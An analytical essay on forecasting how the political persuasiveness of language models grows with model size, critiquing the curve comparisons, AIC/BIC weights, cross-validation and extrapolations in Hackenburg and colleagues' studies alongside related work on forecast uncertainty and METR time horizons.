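Choosing a formula because it is easy to interpret is sensible for describing the tested models, but it is a weaker basis for extrapolation because such a formula is not necessarily more accurate at larger sizes. For a forecast, it is better to choose the candidate curves before looking at the results, include at least one with a ceiling and one without, and publish the predictions of every curve that fits reasonably well.

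## Comparing the curves and extrapolating to 3 and 30 trillion parameters

Hackenburg and colleagues fitted five curves to the same readers' answers. A model with 30 trillion parameters would be 1.25 percentage points more persuasive than one with 300 billion according to their log-logistic curve, and could be as much as 5 points more persuasive according to their power law. They preferred the smaller forecast because the log-logistic curve fitted best. That reason is good only if the curve fitted clearly better and if a better fit to the tested models makes a curve more trustworthy at much larger sizes. The evidence on both points is weaker than it appears from the published scores.

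### How AIC and BIC work

A curve with more adjustable constants will almost always fit the data more closely, even if the extra constants only capture noise. Researchers therefore compare curves with scores that add a penalty for each constant. Two common ones are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2 ln *L* + 2*K*

BIC = −2 ln *L* + *K* ln *n*.

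Here *L* is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted curve. A better fit makes −2 ln *L* smaller, so lower scores are better. *n* is the number of observations, and *K* is the number of constants estimated from the data. *K* includes the typical size of the errors as well as the constants in the formula (Burnham and Anderson, 2004, *Multimodel Inference*). A log-linear curve has two constants in its formula, so its *K* is 3.

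AIC's penalty for each constant is 2, while BIC's is ln *n*, which exceeds 2 for any dataset with at least eight observations and keeps growing with the data. AIC estimates which curve would best approximate new data from the same source when fitted to the amount of data available. As the dataset grows without limit, BIC selects the simplest of the candidates that come closest to the truth. Burnham and Anderson mostly favor AIC because they expect real phenomena to involve many effects of decreasing size, in which case BIC can choose a curve that is too simple for the sample.

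Only the differences in AIC between curves are meaningful, because a single value, such as 187,906, depends on the size of the dataset. Burnham and Anderson suggest that a curve within 2 points of the lowest AIC has substantial support, one 4 to 7 points above it has considerably less, and one more than 10 points above it has essentially none.

### The scores of the five curves

Hackenburg and colleagues report AIC, BIC and a cross-validation error, explained further below, for each curve.

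| Curve | AIC | BIC | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 187,905.62 | 187,937.14 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | 187,908.47 | 187,939.99 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear | 187,915.05 | 187,938.68 | 1.47 |
| Power law | 187,916.95 | 187,940.59 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | 188,001.05 | 188,024.69 | 3.17 |

The saturating-growth curve, which has to start from zero agreement, does far worse than the others on every measure. The ranking of the other curves depends on the score used. In AIC, the log-linear curve trails the log-logistic one by 9.43 points, which means it has almost no support under Burnham and Anderson's rule. In BIC, it trails by only 1.54 points and ranks ahead of the logistic curve.

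AIC and BIC differ because they penalize the log-logistic curve's one extra constant by different amounts. The log-logistic curve fits better, with a −2 ln *L* 11.43 lower than the log-linear curve's. AIC subtracts 2 from that advantage, and BIC subtracts 9.88.

Burnham and Anderson also describe how to turn the gaps into weights. A curve with a gap of Δ from the best score has a relative likelihood of e^(−Δ/2), and dividing each candidate's likelihood by their sum gives weights that add up to 1. The log-linear curve's relative likelihood is 0.009 with the AIC gap and 0.46 with the BIC gap.

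| Curve | Gap in AIC | Weight from AIC | Gap in BIC | Weight from BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0 | 79.8% | 0 | 53.1% |
| Logistic | 2.85 | 19.2% | 2.85 | 12.8% |
| Log-linear | 9.43 | 0.7% | 1.54 | 24.6% |
| Power law | 11.33 | 0.3% | 3.45 | 9.5% |
| Saturating growth | 95.43 | 0.0% | 87.55 | 0.0% |

The log-linear curve and the power law, neither of which has a ceiling, together get about 1 percent of the weight under AIC and 34 percent under BIC. Continued steady gains therefore look almost impossible under AIC but have about a one-in-three chance under BIC. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the log-logistic curve's improvement over some of the others "is not dramatic" and that the BIC values are similar for every curve except saturating growth.

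### Working back from the penalties

The published AIC and BIC scores also indicate how many parameters and observations the researchers used in each fit. Subtracting AIC from BIC cancels the likelihood and leaves *K*(ln *n* − 2), where *K* is the number of estimated parameters and *n* is the number of observations. This difference is 31.52 for the logistic and log-logistic curves and about 23.64 for the other three. If *K* is 4 for the first group and 3 for the second, both differences give ln *n* = 9.88, or about 19,500 observations, which matches the number of people who read a model-written message.

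One of the estimated constants is the size of the errors, so the power law's formula had only two. A power law that approaches a ceiling normally needs three, so the researchers apparently did not try that form. The logistic and log-logistic curves had three constants each but different scores, so they must be different curves, and the logistic curve was probably a function of the parameter count *N* rather than its logarithm.

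The comparison did not include a power law with a ceiling. The researchers fitted the curves to levels of agreement, and a log-logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the size *k*. If average agreement levels off near 60 on the 100-point scale, it would be about 30 at *k*, far below the agreement of people who read no message. All 24 models would then lie on the upper part of the S, where a log-logistic curve is close to a power law approaching a ceiling. The log-logistic curve's better fit therefore favors a curve with a ceiling over one without, but it is not evidence against power laws that level off, such as the ones researchers fit to loss.

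A power law with a ceiling would probably have fitted about as well as the log-logistic curve. If it had the same BIC, including it would cut the combined weight of the two curves without a ceiling from 34 to 22 percent, even though the data were the same. Burnham and Anderson stress that such weights depend on the set of candidates. BIC weights give every candidate the same prior probability, so adding similar curves of one kind raises the combined weight of that kind.

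### Correcting for having only 24 models

The scores exaggerate the log-logistic curve's advantage because they treat all 19,500 answers as independent, but answers from people who read the same model's messages are not independent evidence about the curve. The scores imply that individual answers differ from the log-logistic curve with a standard deviation of 30.03 points, compared with 30.04 for the log-linear curve. This tiny difference becomes an advantage of 11.43 only because the formula multiplies it by the number of answers.

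The estimates from the meta-analysis allow a rough correction. Each of the four largest models has about 2,400 readers, so with independent answers the variance of its average would be about 0.37 squared points. Differences between models of the same size and between messages add about 1.35, which makes the true variance about 4.7 times as large as the fit assumes. For the 14 smallest models, which have fewer readers, the factor is only about 1.5. Dividing the advantage of 11.43 by these factors leaves between 2.5 and 7.5, depending on which models most of the improvement comes from. The figure is probably toward the lower end, because the largest models matter most for detecting a bend near the top.

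With only 24 models, AIC itself needs an adjustment. Burnham and Anderson recommend adding

2*K*(*K* + 1)/(*n* − *K* − 1)

to AIC unless there are more than about 40 observations per constant. With 19,500 readers this term is negligible, but with 24 models it adds 2.1 to the log-logistic curve's score and 1.2 to the log-linear curve's. After both corrections, the log-logistic curve's lead in AIC shrinks from 9.4 to somewhere between 4.6 and −0.5, where a negative number means that the log-linear curve is ahead. Saturating growth would still trail by about 18 points or more, so that result is solid.

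A related problem is that BIC's penalty depends on what counts as an observation. *Using Bonferroni, BIC and AIC to assess evidence for alternative biological pathways*, a study of fertility treatment models, notes that when data have several levels, the sample size can be counted at any of them, such as embryos or treatment cycles. The persuasion study could likewise have counted readers or language models. Counting language models (*n* = 24) lowers BIC's penalty for a constant from 9.88 to 3.18.

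Correcting only the BIC penalty would make the comparison worse. The log-logistic curve's lead over the log-linear one would grow from 1.5 to 8.3 points, because the likelihood would still treat every reader as independent. Correcting the likelihood as well brings the lead to between 4.3 and −0.7 points, similar to the lead under the corrected AIC. The published BIC seems more cautious than the published AIC mainly because it treats readers as independent in both the likelihood and the penalty, and the two effects partly cancel.

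The corrected figures also agree better with the preregistered meta-analysis, which allowed for differences between models and showed no reliable curvature. The evidence for curvature is therefore moderate at best and may be nonexistent.

Small samples also make AIC and BIC scores less reliable. *Is UWLS Really Better for Medical Research?* tested both on simulated meta-analyses, in which the correct statistical model was known. When the true effects varied between studies, AIC picked the correct model 15 percent of the time with 10 estimates and 51 percent with 100. BIC did slightly worse, at 14 and 46 percent. These percentages do not carry over directly to size curves, because the simulation compared ways of pooling medical results. But 24 language models that differ in ways unrelated to size are a similarly small and varied sample.

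### Predicting a model left out of the fit

Cross-validation tests a curve on data that played no part in fitting it. Hackenburg and colleagues left out one language model at a time, as follows:

1. Remove all the readers of one model.
2. Fit the curve to the readers of the other 23.
3. Use it to predict the average agreement among readers of the missing model, and record the error.
4. Repeat for each of the 24 models, then average the errors.

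Cross-validation is a more relevant test than AIC on individual answers because it measures how well a curve predicts a model it wasn't fitted to, which is also what a forecast has to do. AIC on individual answers in effect measures how well the curve would predict answers from more readers of the same 24 models. Cross-validation also needs no explicit penalty for extra constants, because a curve that follows the noise in 23 models will tend to predict the 24th badly.

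Four of the curves perform almost equally well on this test. The logistic curve is slightly ahead, with an average error of 1.39 points, and the log-logistic curve beats the log-linear one by only 0.07 points. Much of each error is probably noise that no curve could remove. Answers, messages and models of the same size vary enough that even the true curve would miss a model's average by about 1.4 points, assuming the reported figures are averages of absolute errors. A few models could easily account for a difference of 0.07 points. Publishing the 24 separate errors for each curve would let readers check this.

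The test also provides little evidence about extrapolation, because nearly every omitted model is similar in size to others that remain in the data. Even when the researchers leave out Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo remains at the same assumed size of 300 billion parameters. The procedure never requires a curve to predict the result for a model larger than all those it was fitted to. The curves differ mainly beyond the fitted sizes, so they can have almost equal cross-validation errors but give very different forecasts.

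### The forecasts

The table compares the published forecasts with figures for the other curves. All the gains are relative to a model with 300 billion parameters.

| Curve | Gain at 3 trillion (points) | Gain at 30 trillion (points) | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | about 0 | about 0 | inferred from the curve's shape |
| Log-logistic | less than 1 | 1.25 | published extrapolation |
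| Power law | about 2.5 | perhaps as much as 5 | second figure published, first calculated from it |
| Log-linear | 2.9 | 5.8 | calculated from the preregistered slope |

The logistic row assumes that the curve is a function of *N* itself. Such a curve rises most of the way to its ceiling while *N* grows about twentyfold. If it matched the gains among models below 10 billion parameters, it would be nearly flat by 300 billion.

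The paper's power law forecasts that average agreement will rise "perhaps by as much as 5 percentage points". The paper doesn't give a model size for this forecast, but it presumably applies to 30 trillion parameters, the larger of the two sizes. If average agreement is about 60% at 300 billion parameters, a 5-point gain over two tenfold increases in size means multiplying agreement by about 1.041 each time. The first increase adds about 2.45 points and the second about 2.55.

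These steps are nearly equal, so this power law is almost a log-linear curve. A log-linear curve fitted to the same answers in the same way would give a gain of roughly 4.7 points at 30 trillion parameters. The preregistered slope gives 5.8 points because it comes from the meta-analysis, which weights the models differently. If the trend stays log-linear up to that size, the slope's confidence interval implies a gain of 3.0 to 8.6 points, which excludes the log-logistic forecast of 1.25.

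The preregistered log-linear curve forecasts about as large a gain as the power law's 5 points. The relevant gap in fit is therefore the 1.54 BIC points between the log-logistic and log-linear curves, rather than the 3.45 between the log-logistic curve and the power law. In the paper's discussion, the researchers contrast the log-logistic forecast of about 1 point with the power law's, which makes the larger forecast look as if it depended on an unusual curve that fitted worse than the preregistered one.

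The published forecasts for the log-logistic curve also leave its ceiling uncertain. They put the gain over a model with 300 billion parameters at less than 1 point for 3 trillion parameters and 1.25 points for 30 trillion. Near the ceiling, each tenfold increase in size closes about the same share of the remaining gap. If the first increase adds 0.9 points and the second 0.35, all further increases would add only about 0.2, so the ceiling is about 1.5 points above the 300-billion-parameter model. If the first adds 0.7 and the second 0.55, the ceiling is about 3.3 points above it. The phrase "effective ceiling" fits the first case much better.

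Burnham and Anderson recommend basing predictions on a weighted average of all the candidate models instead of on the best one alone. The average forecast at 30 trillion parameters is about 1.0 point with the published AIC weights and about 2.3 points with the BIC weights, although the data and the curves are the same. (Both averages use 4.7 points for the log-linear curve.) The BIC average also describes any likely outcome poorly, since no single curve forecasts a gain between 1.25 and 4.7 points.

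### One point or five in an election

Hackenburg and colleagues note that the difference between 1 and 5 points can matter a great deal in politics. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, says in its summary of the study that a 5-point swing across millions of voters can decide elections.

For example, suppose a candidate trails by 49 percent to 51, and a fifth of voters read a message from the candidate's campaign. If the larger model persuades an extra 5 in 100 of those readers to switch to the candidate, 1 percent of the electorate switches and the race is tied. If it persuades only an extra 1 in 100, the candidate still loses by 49.2 percent to 50.8.

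The real effect would probably be smaller, since a 5-point rise in average agreement with a policy need not change 5 votes in 100. The gain would also largely cancel out if the opposing campaign used an equally large model, and some of it would fade before election day. In Hackenburg's later study of conversations with AI models, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effects of messages lasted equally well, a gain of 5 points would shrink to about 2, and one of 1.25 to about half a point. After such discounts, one forecast would still be four times the other, and a campaign or regulator could reasonably respond differently to the two.

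Bocconi's summary reports a gain of less than 1 point for models with "3 trillion or more" parameters. That is too low for 30 trillion, where even the log-logistic curve gives a gain of 1.25 points. The summary also leaves out the larger forecasts from the other curves.

### The case for the log-logistic curve

Hackenburg and colleagues give two reasons besides the fit for trusting the log-logistic curve. First, its advantage in AIC grew when they assumed 1.7 trillion parameters for the commercial models, but that would happen even if the true relationship were straight. Second, they note that the shape agrees with recent theoretical work in other domains, citing *Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning* by Arora and colleagues (2024). That paper studies how a model's predictions improve as its prompt contains more examples. It gives no particular reason to expect the same shape when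 the model itself grows and the outcome is a change in human opinion.

The researchers say that the comparison was exploratory and that uncertainty remains. The five-curve comparison and the extrapolation are in the published paper but not in the main text of their preprint from nine months earlier. Exploring other curves was sensible, since a straight line on a logarithmic axis was unlikely to hold indefinitely. But they chose the candidate curves and fitting method after collecting the data, and the paper lists the forecast of less than 1 point among its main contributions. The abstract's suggestion that growth "by several orders of magnitude" may not significantly increase persuasiveness depends much more on the exploratory curve than on the preregistered one.

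Hackenburg's study of conversations fitted a log-linear curve to 17 base models, measuring their scale by training compute. It estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points (95 percent interval 1.07 to 2.13), and so forecast a gain of 3.19 points for a model with 100 times the compute of the leading models of early 2025. If developers split that increase equally between parameters and training text, the model would have 10 times as many parameters. The forecast is then close to the 2.9 points that the log-linear slope gives for single messages, and more than three times what the log-logistic curve gives.

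The similarity may be a coincidence, because people respond more strongly to conversations than to single messages, and conversations may also benefit more from larger models. The later study also does not rule out that the curve levels off. Among open models with identical post-training, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points. Among models tuned by their developers, which included the largest ones, it added 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Leveling off could explain that difference, but so could the developers' different post-training methods.

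## Stating the range of predictions the data allow

The forecast that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion is a point estimate from one fitted curve. To show how far off such an estimate could be, researchers usually draw a confidence band, a strip around the fitted curve that would contain the true curve in most repetitions of the study. Researchers calculate the band assuming that the curve's formula is right, so it leaves out two kinds of uncertainty that matter a great deal for a forecast.

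| Source of uncertainty | Example from the persuasion study | In an ordinary confidence band? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the scores | Other readers would have given slightly different answers | Yes, if the analysis describes the noise correctly |
| The constants within one curve | The log-linear slope could be 0.7 or 1.8 | Yes |
| The choice of curve | The true curve could be log-linear or log-logistic | No |
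| Change outside the tested range | Developers of very large models could run short of training text | No |

### What the band around one curve covers

Hackenburg and colleagues report a confidence interval for the log-linear slope that implies a gain of 1.5 to 4.3 points from a tenfold increase in size. The interval widens in proportion to the distance on the logarithmic axis, from 2.8 points after one tenfold increase to 5.6 points after two.

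This interval describes the average gain over many models and many issues. A campaign or regulator is more likely to care about one particular model. Models of the same size differ in persuasiveness, with a standard deviation of about 0.98 points. The slope also varies across issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Adding these variances to the variance of the average slope gives the wider ranges below.

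| Forecast gain from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|
| Average model of each size, average issue | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| One particular 3-trillion model against the average 300-billion model | 0.5 to 5.3 |
| One particular model of each size | −0.2 to 6.0 |
| Average model of each size, one particular issue | −1.3 to 7.1 |

So even if the log-linear curve is exactly right, the next very large model could be no more persuasive than a particular model a tenth of its size. The calculation treats the two standard deviations as known, but the data give only rough estimates of them.

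All four ranges still depend on the log-linear curve, and the first leaves out the log-logistic forecast of less than 1 point altogether.

### Averaging over several curves

One remedy is to weight each curve and combine their forecasts. The combined range includes the uncertainty within each curve and the disagreement between them. To see how much the weights matter, suppose the log-logistic forecast for 3 trillion parameters is 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.4. Both numbers are assumptions chosen to agree with the published "less than 1 point". The log-linear forecast is 2.9 points with a standard error of 0.72.

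| Weight on the log-linear curve | Basis for the weight | Average forecast (points) | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | log-logistic curve alone | 0.8 | 0.0 to 1.6 |
| 1% | published AIC | 0.8 | 0.0 to 1.7 |
| 9% | corrected AIC, at its most favorable to the log-logistic curve | 1.0 | 0.0 to 3.3 |
| 34% | published BIC | 1.5 | 0.1 to 3.9 |
| 56% | corrected AIC, at its least favorable to the log-logistic curve | 2.0 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
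| 100% | log-linear curve alone | 2.9 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

The figures of 1 and 34 percent are the combined weights of the two curves without a ceiling. The corrected weights use the earlier adjustment for the small sample of 24 models.

The range is most sensitive to changes in small weights. Raising the log-linear curve's weight from 1 to 9 percent moves the average forecast by only 0.2 points but nearly doubles the upper limit. A 95 percent range leaves out 2.5 percent of the probability at each end, so a curve with less weight than that can hardly affect the limit, while one with slightly more can move it a lot. AIC scores from 24 models are not enough to determine whether the log-linear curve deserves a weight of 1 percent or 9. A forecaster who accepts any weight between 9 and 56 percent would do best to report a gain of roughly 0 to 4 points.

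A more basic limit of averaging is that the weights always add up to 100 percent, even if every candidate curve is wrong. They measure only how the curves compare with one another, not how likely it is that any of them holds at 3 trillion parameters.

### Every fit that is almost as good as the best

Uncertainty for a single type of curve can also be larger than a standard error suggests, because very different constants may fit the data almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the forecasts from all of these fits. They call the problem the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman took from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

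Their method starts by setting a tolerance. The near-optimal set contains every choice of constants whose misfit, the quantity the fitting procedure minimizes, is within that tolerance of the minimum. Each choice gives a prediction at the target size, and the prediction envelope is the range from the lowest prediction to the highest.

For the power laws with a ceiling fitted earlier to invented persuasion data, a tolerance of about 10 percent in the typical error gives a range of 10.5 to 11.4 points at 3 trillion parameters. A tolerance matching a 95 percent confidence interval would be much looser because there are only eight measurements. It would also include the curve with an exponent of 0.20, which lowers the bottom of the range to 9.9 points or less.

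Finding the whole near-optimal set is harder than finding one good fit, because an ordinary search tests individual points and can miss regions between them. Mlodozeniec and Frei instead use branch and bound, a technique that rules out whole regions at once:

1. Set a lowest and highest allowed value for each constant. Together these limits form a box that contains every curve under consideration.
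2. Rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss at every tested size. The box's lowest corner then gives the lowest prediction of any curve in the box, and its highest corner gives the highest.
3. Compare each measurement with that range of predictions. If the measurement lies outside, the distance to the range is an error that every curve in the box must make. Combining these errors gives a lower bound on the misfit.
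4. Discard the box if its lower bound is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise cut it in half and repeat the test on both halves.
5. Stop when the best fit found is within the tolerance of the lowest bound among the remaining boxes.

For example, suppose a box allows a floor of 1.0 to 1.2 and an excess over the floor of 0.8 to 1.0 at the smallest tested size, and that each 2.7-fold increase in size multiplies the excess by 0.7 to 0.8. After two such increases, the lowest prediction is 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.7² = 1.39 and the highest is 1.2 + 1.0 × 0.8² = 1.84. If the measured loss at that size is 1.30, this one calculation shows that all of the infinitely many curves in the box predict a loss at least 0.09 too high.

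To find the top of the envelope, the algorithm works through the boxes in order of their highest prediction at the target size. It discards boxes that cannot contain a near-optimal fit and splits the others until the box with the highest prediction contains only near-optimal fits, within a small tolerance. It finds the bottom in the same way, using the lowest predictions. Together, the two searches guarantee mathematically that no near-optimal fit within the original limits predicts a value outside the envelope.

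### A 75-fold disagreement between two good fits

Mlodozeniec and Frei used artificial data to show that almost equally good fits can give very different predictions. They generated ten losses for training compute between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ operations, with 2 percent noise, and fitted a power law with a floor. Two fits had errors that differed by less than 0.12 percent, and both were within 1 percent of the optimum. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

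The predicted losses differ much less, with an envelope of only 0.120 to 0.239 at that point. Near a floor, a small reduction in loss takes an enormous amount of compute, so forecasts that differ modestly in loss differ hugely in the compute they imply. A forecaster therefore has to state whether the range refers to loss or compute.

Mlodozeniec and Frei built this example to be ambiguous, so 74.6 is not a typical value. They also examined four real datasets, with 81 to 149 training runs each: the Chinchilla and Llama 3 experiments, a set of Apple runs, and the open Delphi models. They fitted the five-constant loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to each dataset, using a standard search from 3,125 starting points. They then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well and gave the most extreme predictions at 300 times the largest compute. These fits' predictions of the compute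 needed for a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

Part of that spread comes from poor optimization. The standard fits exceeded the lowest possible misfit by 2 to 180 percent, and the worse a standard fit is, the more alternative fits can match it. More starting points usually narrowed the range, but on the Llama 3 data, a search from 32 points found a better fit than one from 3,125. But the researchers found the extreme fits by local search, because guaranteed envelopes for five constants were beyond their computing budget, so the true ranges for fits of that quality can only be wider.

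### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies only within the limits set at the start and does not account for measurement noise. Each loss in the four datasets comes from a single training run, and a run with different random starting values would shift the fitted curve and its envelope. The 1 percent tolerance is far stricter than this noise would justify. With ten measurements and three constants, a 95 percent interval from ordinary least squares would admit curves whose sum of squared errors is up to about 80 percent above the minimum.

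The most serious omission is that the fitted formula itself may be wrong. In the artificial example, the true curve is a power law with no floor, whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei's formula for this curve gives a loss of about 0.045 at 300 times the largest compute, while the guaranteed envelope starts at 0.120. Every near-optimal fit therefore overestimates the loss by a factor of at least 2.6. The fitted formula could represent the slower improvement only as an approach to a floor, so all the good fits predicted a nonexistent floor.

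The log-logistic forecast for persuasion carries the same risk. If gains become smaller at some model size but then continue steadily, a curve with a built-in ceiling will tend to make the slowdown look like a limit. Hackenburg and colleagues have published the data and code needed to compute an envelope of near-optimal log-logistic curves. This would be worth doing, although every curve in the envelope would have a ceiling.

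### Bayesian forecasts and their prior

A Bayesian forecast starts from a prior, a set of probabilities assigned to different curves before seeing the data. It then raises the probability of curves that fit the data well and lowers the probability of the rest. The result is a probability for every possible outcome at the target size. In principle, this accounts for uncertainty from noise, the curve's constants and the choice of curve, as long as the prior includes the right kinds of curve.

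The forecast is difficult to compute when the prior contains many shapes. Lee and colleagues solve this by training a neural network, called a prior-data fitted network, to make the forecast. They drew 1.6 million artificial curves from their prior, cut each one at some point, and trained the network to predict the rest from the part before the cut. The network outputs a probability for each of 1,000 ranges of values. Once trained, it can forecast a new curve almost instantly.

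The prior describes error, which usually falls with scale. It includes curves that fall smoothly, curves that fall with up to three changes of slope, and curves that fall, rise and fall again. The last shape, known as double descent, occurs in practice.

Lee and colleagues tested how well the network predicted the later parts of more than 300 real curves, most of which show performance against the amount of training data instead of model size. On image classification, its typical error was about 2.8 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the best conventional fit. On double-descent curves, the figures were 3.4 and 4.7 percent. On machine translation, it did worse than a Bayesian fit of one simpler formula, with an error of 2.5 percent against 1.4 percent. The researchers suspect that those curves were so regular that including more complicated shapes in the prior made the predictions worse.

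They also checked calibration, which is whether outcomes given a probability of 80 percent happen 80 percent of the time. The network was better calibrated than the alternatives on three of four groups of curves. But its average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.05 to 0.11, which corresponds to gaps of roughly 23 to 34 percentage points. The stated probabilities are therefore imprecise, although some of the gap may arise because neighboring points on a curve tend to miss in the same direction.

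The results depend heavily on the prior. When Lee and colleagues trained the network only on curves from one simple decreasing formula, its typical error on double-descent curves was 13 percent rather than 3 percent. They also adjusted the prior by eye until its curves resembled real ones from various fields. This is reasonable when many real curves are available, but persuasion researchers have no comparable collection.

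The network's training examples also never included a curve that was falling where the data ended and changed slope later. Lee and colleagues argue that such a change is too hard to predict and that allowing for it would make the forecasts excessively uncertain. Excluding these curves probably improves average accuracy, but the stated range then omits the possibility that a steady trend will break just beyond the largest tested model. In one of their double-descent examples, the data stopped before the curve turned upward, and the network did not predict the turn.

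For persuasion, even a simple prior about whether there is a ceiling affects the conclusion. Leaving aside saturating growth, the published BIC scores favor the curves with a ceiling by about 2 to 1. A forecaster who was 80 percent sure of a ceiling and updates correctly on these scores should end up about 89 percent sure, while one who was 80 percent sure there was no ceiling should still be 67 percent sure of that.

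### How modeling choices change a measured time horizon

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how to check a capability estimate against many alternative analyses. METR gives AI models about 230 tasks and, for each model, fits an S-shaped curve relating success rate to the time the tasks take people. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The standard analysis gave almost 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on this measure when METR published the note in March 2026.

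| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Strangely, the model gets credit for more successes in the second row but has a shorter horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve and move its 50 percent point to a longer task. No task takes more than 30 hours, so there is little data at the long end to correct this. METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the success rates, and the results for this model varied by a factor of about 1.5.

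METR adjusted for noise because a typical timing of a task can easily be off by a factor of two or three. It added more noise to the task lengths, observed how the horizon changed, and extended that trend backward to zero noise. This adjustment is itself an extrapolation, and METR considers the result very uncertain.

METR computes its published confidence intervals by refitting the curve to resampled tasks and attempts. The intervals account for which tasks happened to be in the set, which METR regards as the largest source of uncertainty, but not for errors in task length or the choice of curve. Most alternatives still gave results inside the intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. The last row of the table is a factor of 2.2 below the standard result, so two defensible choices together can move the estimate to about the lower end of a typical interval.

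METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original work's main authors, says that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. A Bayesian analysis might not help. One participant in the online discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* expected that modeling the noise with only the public data, which has one data point per task, would give "very prior-driven" results.

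## Checking whether the cause of the gains will persist

A good fit cannot show whether a curve continues beyond the tested models. It helps to know why the larger models scored higher, because some causes of improvement have a limit. Suppose every usable message moves readers by 8 points, and a garbled or off-topic one does not move them at all. Four models, each ten times the size of the last, write usable messages 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the time, so their average effects are 2, 4, 6 and 8 points. A log-linear curve fits these results perfectly and predicts 10 points for a fifth model ten times larger than the fourth. But the fourth model's messages are already all usable, so the fifth will also average 8 points unless its messages are better in some other way.

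### Task completion in single messages

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for a cause of this kind in their 720 messages by measuring length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language. They also measured task completion, the score out of 3 for being legible, on topic and on the assigned side. GPT-4 did this scoring after the researchers had checked it against their own ratings of 200 messages. It agreed with them 96 percent of the time overall, but only 91.5 percent of the time on which side a message took.

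Task completion was the only one of these features that significantly predicted a model's persuasiveness. Models that averaged 2 points or less had no estimated effect on readers, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models also completed the task more reliably. When the researchers adjusted for task completion, in effect comparing models of different sizes with the same score, the association between size and persuasiveness shrank toward zero and was no longer significant.

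If task completion is the cause of the gains, improving it further would add almost nothing. The two commercial models completed the task in all 60 messages, so their true failure rate is probably below 5 percent. If a failed message is about 10 points less effective, eliminating the remaining failures would raise the average effect by at most half a point.

The researchers say that this inference should be "held lightly". They did not randomly assign either size or task completion, so a third factor could cause both the higher scores and the greater persuasiveness. For example, a model that reliably stays on topic probably also chooses better arguments, and the three-point score does not measure argument quality.

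The loss of significance is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Before the adjustment, the slope had a standard error of about 0.31. If the adjusted slope has a similar standard error, the test would usually miss a remaining gain of 1 point per tenfold increase in size, which is a slope of 0.43. Two tenfold increases would then add 2 points, more than the 1.25 that the log-logistic curve predicts at 30 trillion parameters. The adjusted slope may well be less certain, because size and task completion rise together and their effects are hard to separate.

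A more direct check would drop every message that scored below 3 and refit the curve to the rest. If larger models still persuaded better, they would have some other advantage. This check would need only the published data and no new readers.

### Model size in conversations

In Hackenburg's study of conversations, published in *Science* in December 2025, UK adults exchanged messages with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The study reports 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different individuals.

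The analysis of scale used 17 models without special training in persuasion. The researchers gave the open models identical post-training on 100,000 example dialogues. These models included Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than five times as large as the largest open model in the single-message study. The table shows the effects of the ten identically tuned models in the first of the study's three experiments.

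| Model | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 26 | 1.7 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 58 | 3.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | 5.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 336 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 5.2 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 768 | 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,296 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6,300 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36,450 | 8.7 |

Task completion probably does not explain the gains in the lower half of this table. Qwen1.5-7B had written single messages about as persuasive as those of the leading commercial models, so it must have been able to stay on topic and argue a case. In conversation it moved people 3.3 points less than Llama 3.1 405B did, a gap about six times its standard error. Larger models evidently have some other advantage that they can use more in a conversation than in a single message.

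The overall slope is 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, but it is 1.83 for the uniformly tuned models and only 0.32 for those tuned by their developers. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but its interval, from 0.11 to 2.72 points, is too wide to tell how large the difference is. In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had the same effect, 8.45 points, even though GPT-4o took an estimated 15 times as much compute to train.

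The study's supplement also reports a test for curvature. The researchers compared a straight line on a logarithmic axis with a flexible curve, scoring each on how well it predicted models left out of the fit. The two were practically tied across all models, and the straight line did slightly better among the developer-tuned models. Among the uniformly tuned models, the flexible curve was ahead by 2.48 units, with a standard error of 1.33. The researchers kept the straight line because this lead was not significant, but it hints at curvature in the group where post-training cannot distort the comparison.

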